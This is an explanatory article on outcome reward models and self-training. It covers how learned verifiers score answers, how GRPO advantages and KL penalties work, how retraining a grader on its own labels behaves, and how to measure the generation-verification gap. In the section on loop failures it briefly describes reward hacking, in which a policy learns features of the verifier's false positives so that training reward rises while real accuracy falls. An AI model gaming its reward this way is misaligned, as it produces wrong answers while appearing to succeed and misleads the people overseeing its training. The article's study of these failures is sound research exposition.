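# Training a reward model on its own scores: when a learned verifier stops being a useful training signal

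## Outcome reward models and the ways their scores are fed back into training

An outcome reward model (ORM) is a learned model that reads a question and a complete answer and returns one score for whether the answer's result is correct. Developers of language models can generate many answers to a question and keep the one that scores highest, or they can use the score as a reward to train the language model to produce answers that score well. In both cases the ORM replaces a person or an answer key as the grader, but it first has to learn from answers that a person or key has marked right or wrong.

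One way to avoid the marking is to have the ORM label new answers and then train it on those labels. Another is to use the ORM to train a language model, whose answers then become new material for the ORM. Machine-learning researchers use the term self-training when a model learns from labels or rewards that it, or a copy of it, produced. Whether this can work depends largely on how the scores are produced and how training uses them.

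### Building an ORM from final answers

The usual recipe goes back to *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), which introduced GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems. The team first fine-tuned a GPT-3 model, the generator, for two passes over the training problems. They then sampled 100 solutions to each problem and labelled each solution by whether it reached the known final answer. This gave about 750,000 labelled solutions from about 7,500 training problems, without anyone having to read them. Finally, they trained a separate language model, the verifier, for one pass on these labels to output the probability that a solution is correct.

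The researchers kept the generator's training short because its solutions began to lose variety after two passes through the data, and the verifier needed varied solutions to learn from. At test time they sampled 100 solutions to each new problem and returned the one that the verifier scored highest. On the full dataset, a 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model without one. They used the verifier's scores only to rank finished solutions, not to train the generator.

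Cobbe and colleagues point out that some solutions reach the right number through bad reasoning and are still labelled correct. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained ORMs on GSM8K and compared their predictions with human judgements of each reasoning step. The predictions nonetheless agreed better with the human judgements than with the final-answer labels used in training. The researchers warn that this may be peculiar to the dataset, but it gives some reason to think that a model's own grades could improve on the labels it was trained on.

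### Three close relatives of an ORM

A process reward model (PRM) grades every step of an answer. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained one on 800,000 human step labels covering 75,000 solutions, and multiplied the step probabilities to score a whole solution. Step labels can also be generated without human labelers. One method samples several continuations from each step and labels the step with the fraction that reach the reference answer. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that these labels still depend on an answer key.

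A prompted judge is a general language model given written instructions for grading. It may never have been trained on correctness labels for the task. The distinction between prompted judges and ORMs is blurry because an ORM can also answer in words. The generative ORM in *ScalePRM* (2025) takes a problem and a solution, followed by the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and outputs one of the two words. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a language model prompted as an ORM can inspect the intermediate steps in its own reasoning before it judges the final answer, so its verdict on the outcome can depend on those steps.

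A rule-based checker involves no learning. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) describes it as a program that extracts the final answer, puts it into a standard form and tests whether it equals a reference; for code, a similar program runs the answer against tests. The checker therefore needs an answer key or test suite for every question, whereas a trained outcome reward model (ORM) can score questions without one. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses "ORM" more broadly, for any reward on the finished answer, including a plain check of the final result. The narrower sense, a trained model, is the useful one for self-training, because a fixed rule has no learned parameters to retrain.

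"Learned verifier" refers to any trained grader, including outcome reward models, process reward models and prompted judges. Results for one type may not hold for another, and are even less likely to hold for rule-based checks or voting.

### From a score to a change in the model

In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained is called the policy. It defines a probability distribution over answers to a prompt, and the standard way to adjust that distribution using ORM scores is the policy gradient. The policy samples several answers to a prompt, and the verifier scores each one. The training program then computes each answer's advantage, which is how far its score is above or below the average for that prompt. Finally, it adjusts the policy's parameters to make answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion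 to the advantage. Because this procedure uses only the numerical score, developers can replace the ORM with a judge, a rule or a vote without changing the other steps.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the version that many later papers use, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). An earlier method, PPO, trains an extra model to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO takes the average score of a group of answers to the same question instead, so that for each answer

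A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

where r is the answer's score and the mean and standard deviation are those of its group. With an outcome score, every token in an answer receives the same advantage. The DeepSeekMath run sampled 64 answers to each question.

As a smaller example, suppose the policy gives eight answers and the verifier scores seven of them 1 and the other 0. The mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation is √(0.875 × 0.125), about 0.331. Each answer with score 1 has an advantage of 0.125 / 0.331, or about +0.38, and the answer with score 0 has an advantage of −0.875 / 0.331, or about −2.65. The eight advantages sum to zero, as they must. *OR Else* (2026) mentions that the estimate depends on which standard deviation the program uses. Dividing by seven instead of eight when computing the variance gives +0.35 and −2.47, a minor difference.

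More generally, if a fraction q of the group scores 1, the advantages are +√((1−q)/q) for those answers and −√(q/(1−q)) for the rest. (*Token Hidden Reward* (2025) also writes GRPO's advantages for 0/1 rewards in terms of q.) Answers with the rarer score therefore get the larger advantage in magnitude, seven times larger per answer in the group of eight. The update moves the policy away from the lone answer scored 0 just as sharply when the verifier has rejected the only correct answer as when it has caught a mistake.

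The formula also discards the size of the gap between scores. If the ORM had scored seven answers 0.90 and the eighth 0.89, the advantages would again be +0.38 and −2.65, unless the implementation guarded against very small standard deviations. A group provides no training signal only when all its scores are identical.

Most versions of the method add a restraint. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, write the objective for training on a learned reward model as

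average score − λ · KL(policy ‖ starting policy)

The second term is the KL penalty, which penalises the policy for moving away from its starting distribution. KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's current probability to its starting probability. The coefficient λ sets the strength of the penalty. DeepSeekMath used 0.04 and describes the penalty as the standard way to limit over-optimisation of the reward model. Some newer recipes, such as *AgentMath* (2025), drop it to encourage exploration.

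The penalty gives less protection than it may seem to, because it keeps the policy near its starting point without using any information about which answers are correct. A policy that maximised this objective exactly would multiply each answer's starting probability by e^(score/λ), up to a common constant. At λ = 0.1, the probability of an answer with score 1 relative to one with score 0 would grow by a factor of e^10, about 22,000, even if the answer with score 1 were wrong.

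That information has to come from a reference reward, which measures correctness with something the training does not use, such as a held-out answer key or a stronger panel of graders. Papers also call this the gold, oracle or ground-truth reward. Anyone training on a learned reward hopes that raising its score will raise the reference reward too, as Razin and colleagues put it for their own setting.

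### The appeal of training without fresh labels

Correctness labels cost money even for easy problems. To build GSM8K, Cobbe and colleagues paid contractors to write problems, had other contractors solve them again, and fixed or discarded those where the answers disagreed. Judging reasoning costs more than judging answers. Uesato and colleagues had human step labels for only 1,560 solutions after removing about a fifth of their data because annotators disagreed or problems were ambiguous.

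The cost of labels is a less serious problem than their availability. Lightman and colleagues could label outcomes automatically because most problems in their mathematics dataset have final answers that are easy to check, but they expected this to stop being true in more complex domains. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that as models reach or pass human expertise in a specialised field, reliable labels become increasingly infeasible to obtain at any price. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) object in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* that a reward model trained on human preferences may be limited by human performance, and that once frozen it cannot improve alongside the language model.

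### Four loops

Researchers have fed reward model scores back into training in several ways, which differ in what the training changes and where the labels come from.

| Loop | What training changes | What stays fixed | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen ORM | The policy | The ORM | Answer key, before the loop starts |
| Self-labelling ORM | The ORM | The answers to be labelled | The ORM's own scores |
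| Self-grading model | One model that both answers and grades | The grading instructions | The model's verdicts on its own answers |
| Majority vote | The policy | The voting rule | The policy's most common answer |

**Frozen ORM.** Uesato and colleagues ran an early version without the policy gradient. For each problem they sampled 96 solutions, kept the one with the highest ORM score, fine-tuned the policy on the kept solutions and repeated. This lowered final-answer error on GSM8K from 14.8% to 12.7% when the policy had first been fine-tuned on worked solutions and the ORM also chose among answers at test time. The ORM stayed fixed throughout. In another variant they retrained it after every round, but this wasn't self-training, because GSM8K supplies the answer to every training problem and the retraining could draw on fresh correctness labels.

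A **self-labelling ORM** is trained at least partly on labels it produced itself. *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (2024) first trains a reward model on a small labelled set. The model then assigns pseudo-labels (labels from a model that the training treats as true) to a larger unlabelled set, and is retrained on the original labels plus the pseudo-labels it was confident in. *ConsistRM* (2026) builds its pseudo-labels by combining a reward model's current judgement with an average of its earlier ones. Neither model is an ORM in the strict sense, though both use the same self-labelling loop. The 2024 model learns which of two answers people prefer, and ConsistRM also works with preferences.

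Yuan and colleagues had a language model write several responses to an instruction and then score them itself, following a grading prompt. They then trained the model on pairs of better and worse responses using direct preference optimisation, which learns from such pairs without a separate reward model. Because the same parameters produce both the responses and the scores, each round of training changes how the model answers and how it grades. The task was following instructions, where correctness is often undefined. *Self Rewarding Self Improving* (Simonds and Lopez, 2025) applied self-judging to arithmetic puzzles and integrals, using reinforcement learning without reference solutions. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) cautions that using one model in both roles makes it harder to ensure that the rewards are accurate.

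**Majority voting** uses no trained grader. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sampled 64 answers to each question, took the most frequent final answer as the label, and gave reward 1 to answers that matched it and 0 to the others. If seven answers in a group of eight agree, each of the seven gets an advantage of +0.38 and the eighth gets −2.65, as in the worked example, whether or not the seven are right. The voting rule is fixed, but the labels can change during training because they come from the answers of the policy being trained. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same kind of label to direct preference optimisation and states that success depends critically on how reliable the self-supervision is.

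### Two ways for a loop to fail

A verifier's scores can stop separating good answers from bad. The policy may have changed until the verifier scores its remaining mistakes about the same as its correct answers, or a reward model may have learned its own errors by retraining on them. Updates can continue even then, because dividing by the standard deviation of the scores turns whatever small differences remain into advantages of the usual size, and those differences may have little to do with correctness.

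The scores can also separate answers clearly but reward the wrong ones. Every verifier accepts some wrong answers, called false positives. When false positives tend to share a feature that the policy can learn to produce, such as a habitual opening phrase, the policy gradient makes that feature more common, just as it would a sound solution method. The training reward then rises while the reference reward stalls or falls. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it looks like a successful run to someone who watches only the training reward.

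## Retraining a reward model on its own labels

The self-labelling loop is the smallest of the four because the training program updates only the ORM and uses only the ORM's own scores. What the ORM learns depends on how the program turns those scores into a training signal, and basic calculus is enough to analyse the three obvious ways of doing this.

### Soft targets, rounded labels and scores as rewards

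Suppose the ORM computes a raw score s, which can be any number, and converts it into a probability of correctness p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Training compares p with a target t through the cross-entropy loss

L = −t log p − (1 − t) log(1 − p)

The gradient of this loss in the score is

dL/ds = p − t

The program moves s against the gradient, so the score rises when p is below the target and falls when p is above it.

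Let the target be the ORM's own probability, which researchers call a soft target. The gradient is then p − p = 0 for every answer, and the ORM learns nothing. Drawing a random label that equals 1 with probability p gives the same zero on average, plus some noise. (This assumes that the program treats t as a constant. If it also differentiates through the target, the loss becomes the entropy of the ORM's output, and minimising that drives p away from 0.5.)

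Many self-training methods round p to a label of 1 or 0 instead. An answer with p = 0.8 gets the label 1 and a gradient of −0.2, so its score goes up. An answer with p = 0.4 gets the label 0 and a gradient of +0.4, so its score goes down. One step of size 1 on the scores moves the probabilities to about 0.83 and 0.31, and further steps move them towards 1 and 0. These updates don't depend on whether the answers are correct, so if the answer at 0.8 is wrong, retraining makes the ORM more confident in a false positive. The gradient is also largest where the ORM is least certain. It is −0.49 at p = 0.51, but only −0.05 at p = 0.95.

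As long as each answer's score moves independently, no score crosses 0.5, so the ORM becomes more confident but its accuracy doesn't change. *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* cites a 2006 book for the same conclusion, that training a model on all of its pseudo-labels leaves its performance unchanged.

The remaining option is to reward the ORM for giving high scores. The gradient of p with respect to s is p(1 − p), which is positive for every answer, so all the scores rise. The ORM does best under this objective by giving every answer a probability near 1, and its scores then no longer separate correct answers from incorrect ones. Developers avoid this by freezing the ORM while its scores serve as rewards, or by training it on labels.

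### Where a useful correction can come from

The calculation above assumes that each score can change independently. In a real network the answers share parameters, so an update for one answer also moves the scores of similar answers. Suppose an ORM scores ten rewordings of the same solution, accepting eight and rejecting two. If the network barely distinguishes the wordings, training on these labels will move all ten probabilities to about 0.8, and it will then accept them all. This fixes two false negatives if the solution is right, but removes the only two correct verdicts if it's wrong. Such smoothing therefore helps when errors are scattered among similar answers and does harm when they cluster.

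Averaging several judgments is another way to get a target that differs from p. It suits graders that write out their verdicts, because repeated samples can disagree. If three judgments are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. If the grader makes the same mistake on a problem every time, voting does not correct it.

Real graders can be close to that second situation. In *GRAM-R²*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) took sixteen votes from a trained reward model on RM-Bench, a test of whether a model picks the better of two responses. Voting raised accuracy from 85.7% to 86.1%. If errors at that rate were independent, the majority of sixteen votes would almost never be wrong, so nearly all of the remaining errors must recur from sample to sample.

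A grader can also work through a solution at length, and the program can then train a quick score to match the slower verdict. This method is promising in mathematics, where the question determines the correct answer and more computation can expose a mistake that a quick score missed. The method won't help with a date or measurement that the model never learned.

Confidence filters keep only the labels whose probabilities lie near 0 or 1. If the ORM's probabilities match its real accuracy, the kept labels are right more often than the discarded ones. But an answer at 0.95 has a gradient of only −0.05, so training on it barely changes the ORM's score for that answer. Most of the benefit has to come from smoothing, in which training on confident labels shifts the scores of nearby, less certain answers.

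All four methods extract knowledge that the model already has. The ORM's parameters, the answer and perhaps some random numbers fully determine a pseudo-label. Anyone who has the answer and the parameters therefore learns nothing more about correctness from the label, or in the notation of information theory

I(truth ; pseudo-label | answer, parameters) = 0

Unlabelled answers add some information, because they show which kinds of answers exist and which resemble each other. This helps only to the extent that similar answers tend to be right or wrong together. None of the four methods will correct an error that the ORM makes across rewordings, repeated samples and long reasoning.

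### Counting the wrong labels

Filtering out low-confidence labels can reduce the number of errors in the training set. Suppose a verifier labels 1,000 answers and gets 80% of them right. Without a filter, 200 wrong labels enter the training set. Now suppose the program keeps only labels to which the verifier gives a probability of at least 0.9. If 500 labels pass and 92% of them are right, only 40 wrong labels enter.

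| Labels used for retraining | Total | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 20% |
| Those above 0.9 in the first round | 500 | 460 | 40 | 8% |
| Those above 0.9 after confidence has grown | 900 | 740 | 160 | 18% |

The filter also discards 340 right labels, which is the price of keeping out 160 wrong ones.

The last row shows a later round. Training on rounded labels has pushed most probabilities towards 0 or 1, so 900 answers now pass the same threshold, although the verifier is still right only 80% of the time. As a result, four times as many wrong labels enter the training set as before. Researchers in semi-supervised learning use the term confirmation bias for this process, in which a model trains on its own mistakes, becomes more confident in them and then selects them again.

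The 40 wrong labels that got through at the start are the verifier's most confident errors rather than a random sample of them, and it probably made many of them for the same reason. A filter can therefore reduce the number of wrong labels while making the remaining ones more alike, and smoothing does harm when wrong labels are alike.

### A small human seed and three rounds of self-labelling

In *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs*, Huang, Fan and colleagues (2024) ran a loop of this kind on four preference datasets. Their reward model scores each response between 0 and 1, but it isn't an ORM because it learns which of two responses people prefer. They trained the starting model on 15% of the labelled pairs available for reward modelling and treated the rest as unlabelled. Each round had three steps.

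1. The reward model scores both responses to every unlabelled question.
2. The program checks what Huang and colleagues call the model's learning status. It looks for pairs in which one response scores above 0.55 and the other below 0.45, and keeps those pairs if there are enough of them (about 600 for HH-RLHF, a dataset of dialogues). If there are too few, it keeps pairs whose scores differ by a wide enough margin, 0.3 in the status check, wherever those scores lie. If too few pairs meet that condition either, training stops.
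3. The program adds the kept pairs to those from earlier rounds and retrains the model. The loss penalises the model whenever the preferred response doesn't lead the other by a set margin.

The cut-offs of 0.55 and 0.45 are loose for what the paper describes as high-confidence data, since a pair with scores of 0.56 and 0.44 passes. The team also tried stricter cut-offs, up to 0.75 and 0.25, and found that the loosest setting gave the most consistent improvement. They chose it by comparing the performance of the resulting reward models, which requires labelled pairs.

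The 15% also understates the outside judgment used, because the team fine-tuned each base model on the preferred responses from a separate 30% of the data before any reward modelling. In UltraFeedback, one of the four datasets, the labels came from GPT-4, not people.

Self-labelling raised accuracy by an average of 7.88 points over the starting model, to within an average of 0.3 points of a reward model trained on all the labels. The first round added the most, 4.54 points on average. The second added the least, and accuracy fell for Llama 2 13B on UltraFeedback. Huang and colleagues conclude that similar data helps less after several rounds and may do harm. By the second round the model already separated the clear pairs, and under their loss a pair past the margin contributes no gradient.

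In the third round, the program switched to selecting pairs by the gap between their scores, which brought in more ambiguous examples, and accuracy on held-out preferences rose again. Huang and colleagues also show that this round widened the gaps between the scores of similar responses, which they interpret as better discrimination. The rise in accuracy is better evidence of this than the wider gaps, which are weak evidence on their own because training on rounded labels widens gaps whether or not the labels are right.

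Self-labelling still worked better when it started with more human labels. On HH-RLHF, self-labelling from 15% of the human labels reached 68.56% accuracy, compared with 70.45% for training on all of them. Starting from 60% reached 71.83%, higher than training on the full set. On Stack Overflow questions, where labelled data was already plentiful, self-labelling improved accuracy by an average of only 2.4 points.

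The paper includes a proof that accuracy never falls from one round to the next. The proof assumes that the starting model beats chance and that more than half of the confident predictions in every round are right. These assumptions are too weak to support the conclusion, because a model that is 80% accurate can get worse by training on labels that are 60% right. Accuracy did fall on UltraFeedback. The assumption about confident predictions also has to hold after each retraining, and confirmation bias would undermine it. Huang and colleagues themselves write that their method still needs a rigorous theoretical analysis.

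### Do the errors harden?

*Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling* provides the best record of preference models' accuracy in each round. Its filter keeps pseudo-labels with a probability of at least 0.8. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of three models on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs with a known better response.

| Model and test | Before self-training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Trained on all true labels |
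|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, average | 52.4 | 55.3 | 62.2 | 62.5 | 65.8 |
| Gemma-2B, reasoning | 51.6 | 41.4 | 68.1 | 66.3 | 68.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, average | 68.8 | 79.0 | 82.8 | 84.2 | 86.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, reasoning | 76.1 | 91.3 | 87.0 | 93.6 | 92.1 |
| PairRM, average | 58.0 | 68.7 | 69.0 | 70.1 | not reported |
| PairRM, reasoning | 48.8 | 54.4 | 58.6 | 57.1 | not reported |

Gemma-2B began with true labels for a quarter of the data and Llama 3 8B with a sixteenth. PairRM used no new labels, but it was already a trained reward model. All three averages rose in every round and then leveled off, much as in Huang and colleagues' experiments.

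The averages hide some large swings in individual categories. Gemma-2B's accuracy on reasoning fell ten points in the first round, to below chance, while its average went up. PairRM's accuracy on Chat Hard, a category of difficult conversational pairs, fell from 53.3% to 43.0% over three rounds.

PairRM's decline looks like confirmation bias, but the evidence is mixed. The researchers attribute falls on Chat Hard to a small model's difficulty in satisfying both the ordinary chat pairs, which favour longer responses, and the hard ones, which favour simpler responses. Gemma-2B scored only 37.5% on Chat Hard even after training on all the true labels. Some of this error therefore seems to come from the preference data itself, and self-training may only pass it on.

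The same researchers also checked whether self-training had merely made Gemma-2B more confident in its mistakes. They compared the model's predicted probabilities with how often it was right, before and after three rounds. At first the model was underconfident, especially when its predicted probabilities were between 0.2 and 0.8. Afterwards its probabilities matched its accuracy more closely. The number of pseudo-labels passing the filter also stopped growing. They made up 56.9% of the training data in the second round and 56.5% in the third.

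This is evidence against a runaway loop, at least over three rounds. But training on rounded labels tends to raise confidence anyway, which is the right direction for an underconfident model. A model that started out overconfident would be a harder test. A more direct test would count how many wrong pseudo-labels survive from one round to the next, which is possible here because the true labels existed and the researchers had only hidden them.

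Newer methods try to break the cycle between rounds. *PerSPL* (2026), which learns individual users' preferences, replaces all its pseudo-labels after each round and restarts the reward model from random parameters, which prevents the model from carrying over confidence stored in the old ones. It also fits its confidence measure only on examples with real labels, so the model's agreement with its own labels can't make it look more reliable. The pseudo-labels still carry errors from one round into the next.

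An older approach uses a separate model to score the quality of each pseudo-label. *SemiReward* (2023) does this for semi-supervised learning in general, but warns that performance might decrease towards the end of training.

### Adding written reasons to the labels

Wang and colleagues used a second model to get more out of each pseudo-label. They first trained this "preference-proving model" on 40,500 response pairs with human-written feedback. Given two responses and a label for which is better, it writes a rationale for the label. They used it to add rationales to a million labelled pairs that had none, then trained the initial reward model on those pairs.

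Self-training then ran for three rounds on unlabelled pairs from Stack Exchange. In each round the reward model chose the better response in each pair, the preference-proving model wrote the rationale, and the reward model trained on both. To limit the damage from wrong labels, the program took a majority vote over several runs of the reward model, dropped low-confidence labels and removed malformed rationales. It also sampled four rationales per pair and kept the one most specific to that pair, using a score that penalises text the model would have found likely anyway.

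The final 8-billion-parameter model reached 85.7% on RM-Bench. A similar model trained on the same million labels, but without rationales or self-training, reached 79.2%. The two models differ in several ways, so the gap doesn't show how much self-labelling contributed. In a longer version of the paper, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2025) removed parts of the training recipe to find out.

| Version | RM-Bench accuracy |
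|---|---|
| Full recipe | 85.7% |
| Rationales for the unlabelled pairs written by the reward model itself | 84.1% |
| No million-pair labelled set | 82.6% |
| Pseudo-labels without any rationales | 80.4% |
| Labelled pairs only, without rationales | 79.2% |

The bottom two rows are the most informative. Without rationales, adding 1.5 million pseudo-labels raised accuracy by about 1.2 points, and part of that gain may come from a final round of fine-tuning on human-annotated data. Most of the improvement appeared only when the model also learned to reason before choosing. This agrees with the derivation, in which a model learns little from its own labels alone.

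The rationales also bring in information from outside the loop. The preference-proving model that writes them is larger, with 14 billion parameters, and learned from human explanations. Even the version that wrote its own rationales during self-training first learned from the larger model's rationales on the labelled pairs.

The preference-proving model writes a justification for whatever label it receives. When the label is wrong, the reward model trains on an argument for the wrong response, and the length and format filters won't catch that argument if it is well written.

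The longer version also tested how strict the confidence filter should be. Each round began with 750,000 pairs, and accuracy was highest when the program kept the 500,000 with the most confident labels. As in the worked example, there was a trade-off: keeping 300,000 left too little to learn from, while keeping 700,000 let in too much noise. The researchers found the best setting by comparing results on benchmarks with known labels.

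### From preferences to correctness

These experiments all concern preferences, and the same mathematics applies to the update. A common form of preference model estimates the probability that response A is better than response B from the difference between their scores. The gradient with respect to that difference is again the probability minus the target, so it is zero when the target is the model's own probability. If that probability is rounded to 0 or 1 instead, the update widens the gap between the scores, even when the model favours the worse response.

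The results on mathematics and code give some reason to expect that written reasoning would also help an ORM. On RM-Bench, Wang and colleagues' full recipe scored 8.7 points higher in mathematics and 8.1 higher in code than the model trained without rationales, but only 1.2 higher in chat. Checking the steps of a solution can settle whether it's right, but no calculation settles which of two friendly replies people will like. However, the same model made no gain on the mathematics questions of a second benchmark, JudgeBench.

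The structure of preference data doesn't carry over to outcome reward models (ORMs). A preference pair always has a winner, even if both responses are wrong. That distinction may be meaningless for an ORM, and training on it could teach the model to give higher scores to the better-written of two wrong answers. A set of answers to a hard question may also contain almost no correct ones, which changes how much harm a given error rate does.

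For example, suppose the verifier that is right 80% of the time is equally accurate on correct and incorrect answers, and only 50 of 1,000 answers to hard questions are correct. It accepts 40 of the correct answers and 190 of the 950 wrong ones. It still makes 200 errors, but now 83% of the answers it labels correct are wrong. A well-calibrated ORM would avoid this by giving lower probabilities to answers on hard questions, but someone has to mark a sample of those answers to find out how much lower the probabilities should be.

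## Testing whether the verifier knows more than the policy

A verifier that produces poor labels can still help improve a policy. In the hard-question example, 83% of the answers the verifier accepted were wrong, compared with 95% of all answers before filtering. Training on the accepted answers could therefore raise the policy's accuracy from 5% to about 17%. For policy training, the verifier's selection only has to be better than the policy's ordinary output, and developers can check this on a small labelled set before training.

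### Defining and measuring the gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call the difference the generation-verification gap. Let f(y | x) be the probability that the policy gives answer y to question x, and let J(f) be the policy's expected accuracy. The verifier g scores each answer, and a function w turns the score into a weight of zero or more. Reweighting gives a new distribution

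f_w(y | x) = f(y | x) · w(score) / (average weight for question x)

and the gap is the accuracy gained:

gap(f, g) = J(f_w) − J(f)

If w is 1 above a threshold and 0 below it, reweighting discards the low-scoring answers. If w is e^(score/λ), reweighting gives the exact optimum under the KL penalty. The definition therefore covers both fine-tuning on accepted answers and reinforcement learning. It also applies to any grader, whether an ORM, a prompted judge or a majority vote.

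For a single question, the gap equals the covariance between weight and correctness, divided by the average weight. It is positive only if correct answers tend to get higher weights than wrong answers to the same question. A verifier that only recognises easy questions has no gap. Suppose the policy always fails one question and gets another right 80% of the time, while the verifier accepts 10% of answers to the first and 90% of answers to the second, regardless of correctness. Pooling the accepted answers would make accuracy appear to rise from 40% to 72%, although the gap is zero on both questions.

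The test has four steps.

1. Sample many answers to each labelled question from the current policy.
2. Score every answer with the verifier, without giving it the answer key.
3. Choose the threshold or weights on one part of the labelled questions.
4. On the remaining questions, compare the accuracy of the reweighted answers with that of all the answers, question by question, and average the differences.

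Splitting the questions matters because choosing a threshold on the test questions makes the gap look larger than it is. Song and colleagues reported results at the thresholds that worked best, so they may have slightly overstated the gap. The labelled set also has to be large enough. If the gain varied between questions with a standard deviation of 20 points, 200 questions would give a standard error of 1.4 points, which is too large to detect a gap of 2 points.

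### A worked example

Suppose the policy answers each question correctly 40% of the time, and the verifier accepts 80% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it accepts 320 of the 400 correct ones and 180 of the 600 wrong ones. So 320 of the 500 accepted answers are correct, or 64%, a gap of 24 points over the policy's 40%.

Filtering multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. Here the odds go from 2/3 to 2/3 × 0.8/0.3 = 16/9, which is again a 64% chance of a correct answer. A verifier that accepted 80% of correct answers and 80% of wrong ones would leave the odds unchanged.

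Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides each question's gain by the gain possible with a perfect verifier. In the example it is 24/60, or 40%. This makes it easier to compare weak and strong policies, since a policy that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one percentage point.

### Model size and the form of the verdict

Song and colleagues measured the gap in seven model families with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters: three generations of Qwen, three of Llama, and Yi-1.5. Nearly all the experiments used base models, which have had no instruction tuning. Each model usually graded its own answers, so the verifiers were prompted judges, not ORMs. For each question, they sampled 128 answers and had the verifier grade each one once.

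The researchers compared several ways of grading. In the multiple-choice form, the score is the probability that the model's next word is "Correct" rather than "Incorrect". In the written form, the model writes a short justification, then gives a yes-or-no verdict or a score from 1 to 10. They also ran tournaments, in which the model compares answers in pairs and the winners advance.

The table shows some of the results on 1,320 test questions from GSM8K. The multiple-choice filter's threshold is the 80th percentile of each question's scores, and the written filter keeps answers that score at least 8. The gaps are in percentage points and the other columns are in per cent.

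| Model | Accuracy | Gap, multiple choice | Gap, written score | Relative gap, written score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5 0.5B | 11.3 | −1.4 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| Qwen-1.5 7B | 53.2 | 7.4 | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| Qwen-1.5 14B | 63.9 | −5.6 | 1.7 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-1.5 72B | 74.6 | 4.8 | 2.5 | 15.0 |
| Llama-2 7B | 11.6 | 2.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Llama-2 70B | 48.4 | 4.9 | 3.4 | 12.2 |
| Qwen-2 72B | 81.7 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 14.3 |

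For written scores, the relative gap grows with pre-training compute. Song and colleagues describe the growth as monotonic and conjecture that it is linear in the log of compute, but in their full results the 4B Qwen-1.5 model has a relative gap of 6.9% and the 7B model only 5.5%. Some instruction-tuned families didn't follow this pattern either, so it may not hold for the models that developers usually train further. The absolute gap shows no clear trend.

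The paper also claims that small models can't improve themselves because their gaps are zero or negative under nearly every method. Its results support this for Qwen-1.5 0.5B, but Llama-2 7B gained 2.2 points from multiple choice and Qwen-2 0.5B gained 3.4. With written verdicts, however, all three models gained less than one point.

Multiple choice often produced larger gaps than written grading, but it was erratic. Filtering with it would have lowered the accuracy of Qwen-1.5 14B's answers by 5.6 points, but raised that of the 7B model from the same family by 7.4. The different forms of verification made partly different mistakes, so combining them could help. For Qwen-2 1.5B, filtering by multiple choice gained 5.3 points, filtering by written scores gained 2.8, and keeping only the answers that passed both filters gained 7.7.

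### Sudoku and trivia

Song and colleagues gave models 288 Sudoku puzzles on a 4-by-4 grid and let them reason in writing both when solving and when checking. Only some of the largest models showed a worthwhile gap, even though solving a Sudoku becomes extremely hard as the grid grows while checking a finished grid stays easy. Filtering raised Qwen-2 72B's accuracy from 8.8% by 17 points and Llama-3.1 70B's from 1.7% to about 7%, but it lowered Llama-3 70B's.

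Song and colleagues suggest that most models' pre-training data included examples of checked mathematics but few of checked Sudoku grids. They acknowledge that they arrived at this explanation after seeing the results. Low starting accuracy may also keep the gap on Sudoku small. The verifier in the worked example would raise a policy's accuracy from 1% to only 2.6%, so a small absolute gap needn't mean that the verifier is useless. The negative gaps are stronger evidence that many of these models couldn't check a grid.

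*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found a similar limit in experiments with Knights and Knaves, puzzles about who is lying. A 4-billion-parameter model could train itself to do better on puzzles with two or three people, but struggled to generate a useful training signal for puzzles with six to eight. Other researchers have reported self-improvement in models as small as 1.5 billion parameters, so size alone doesn't set the threshold. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that the threshold depends on the problem's difficulty and the abilities of both the generator and the verifier.

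By contrast, filtering barely improved accuracy on trivia questions. Qwen-2 72B correctly answered 41.5% of 3,610 questions from the Natural Questions dataset, and filtering its answers raised that by at most 0.3 points. No model gained as much as one point, and several lost accuracy. Song and colleagues reason that a model either learned a fact or didn't, so checking an answer draws on the same memory as producing it.

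Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, dispute that explanation. They invented 150 facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease, and fine-tuned eight models on ten paraphrases of each. The models learned to recognise the correct answer before they could produce it. Recognition also survived later training on unrelated facts better than recall did. They argue that a gap between recognition and recall opens when a model has seen a fact a few times and closes once it has seen the fact often. They think the models in the earlier study had already seen the facts in Natural Questions often enough to close the gap.

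This can't be the whole explanation, because a model that gets 41.5% of the questions right hasn't mastered most of the facts. The result could still arise if the model knew nearly every fact either well or not at all. Song and colleagues also used only multiple-choice grading on these questions, so another form of grading might have given a different result.

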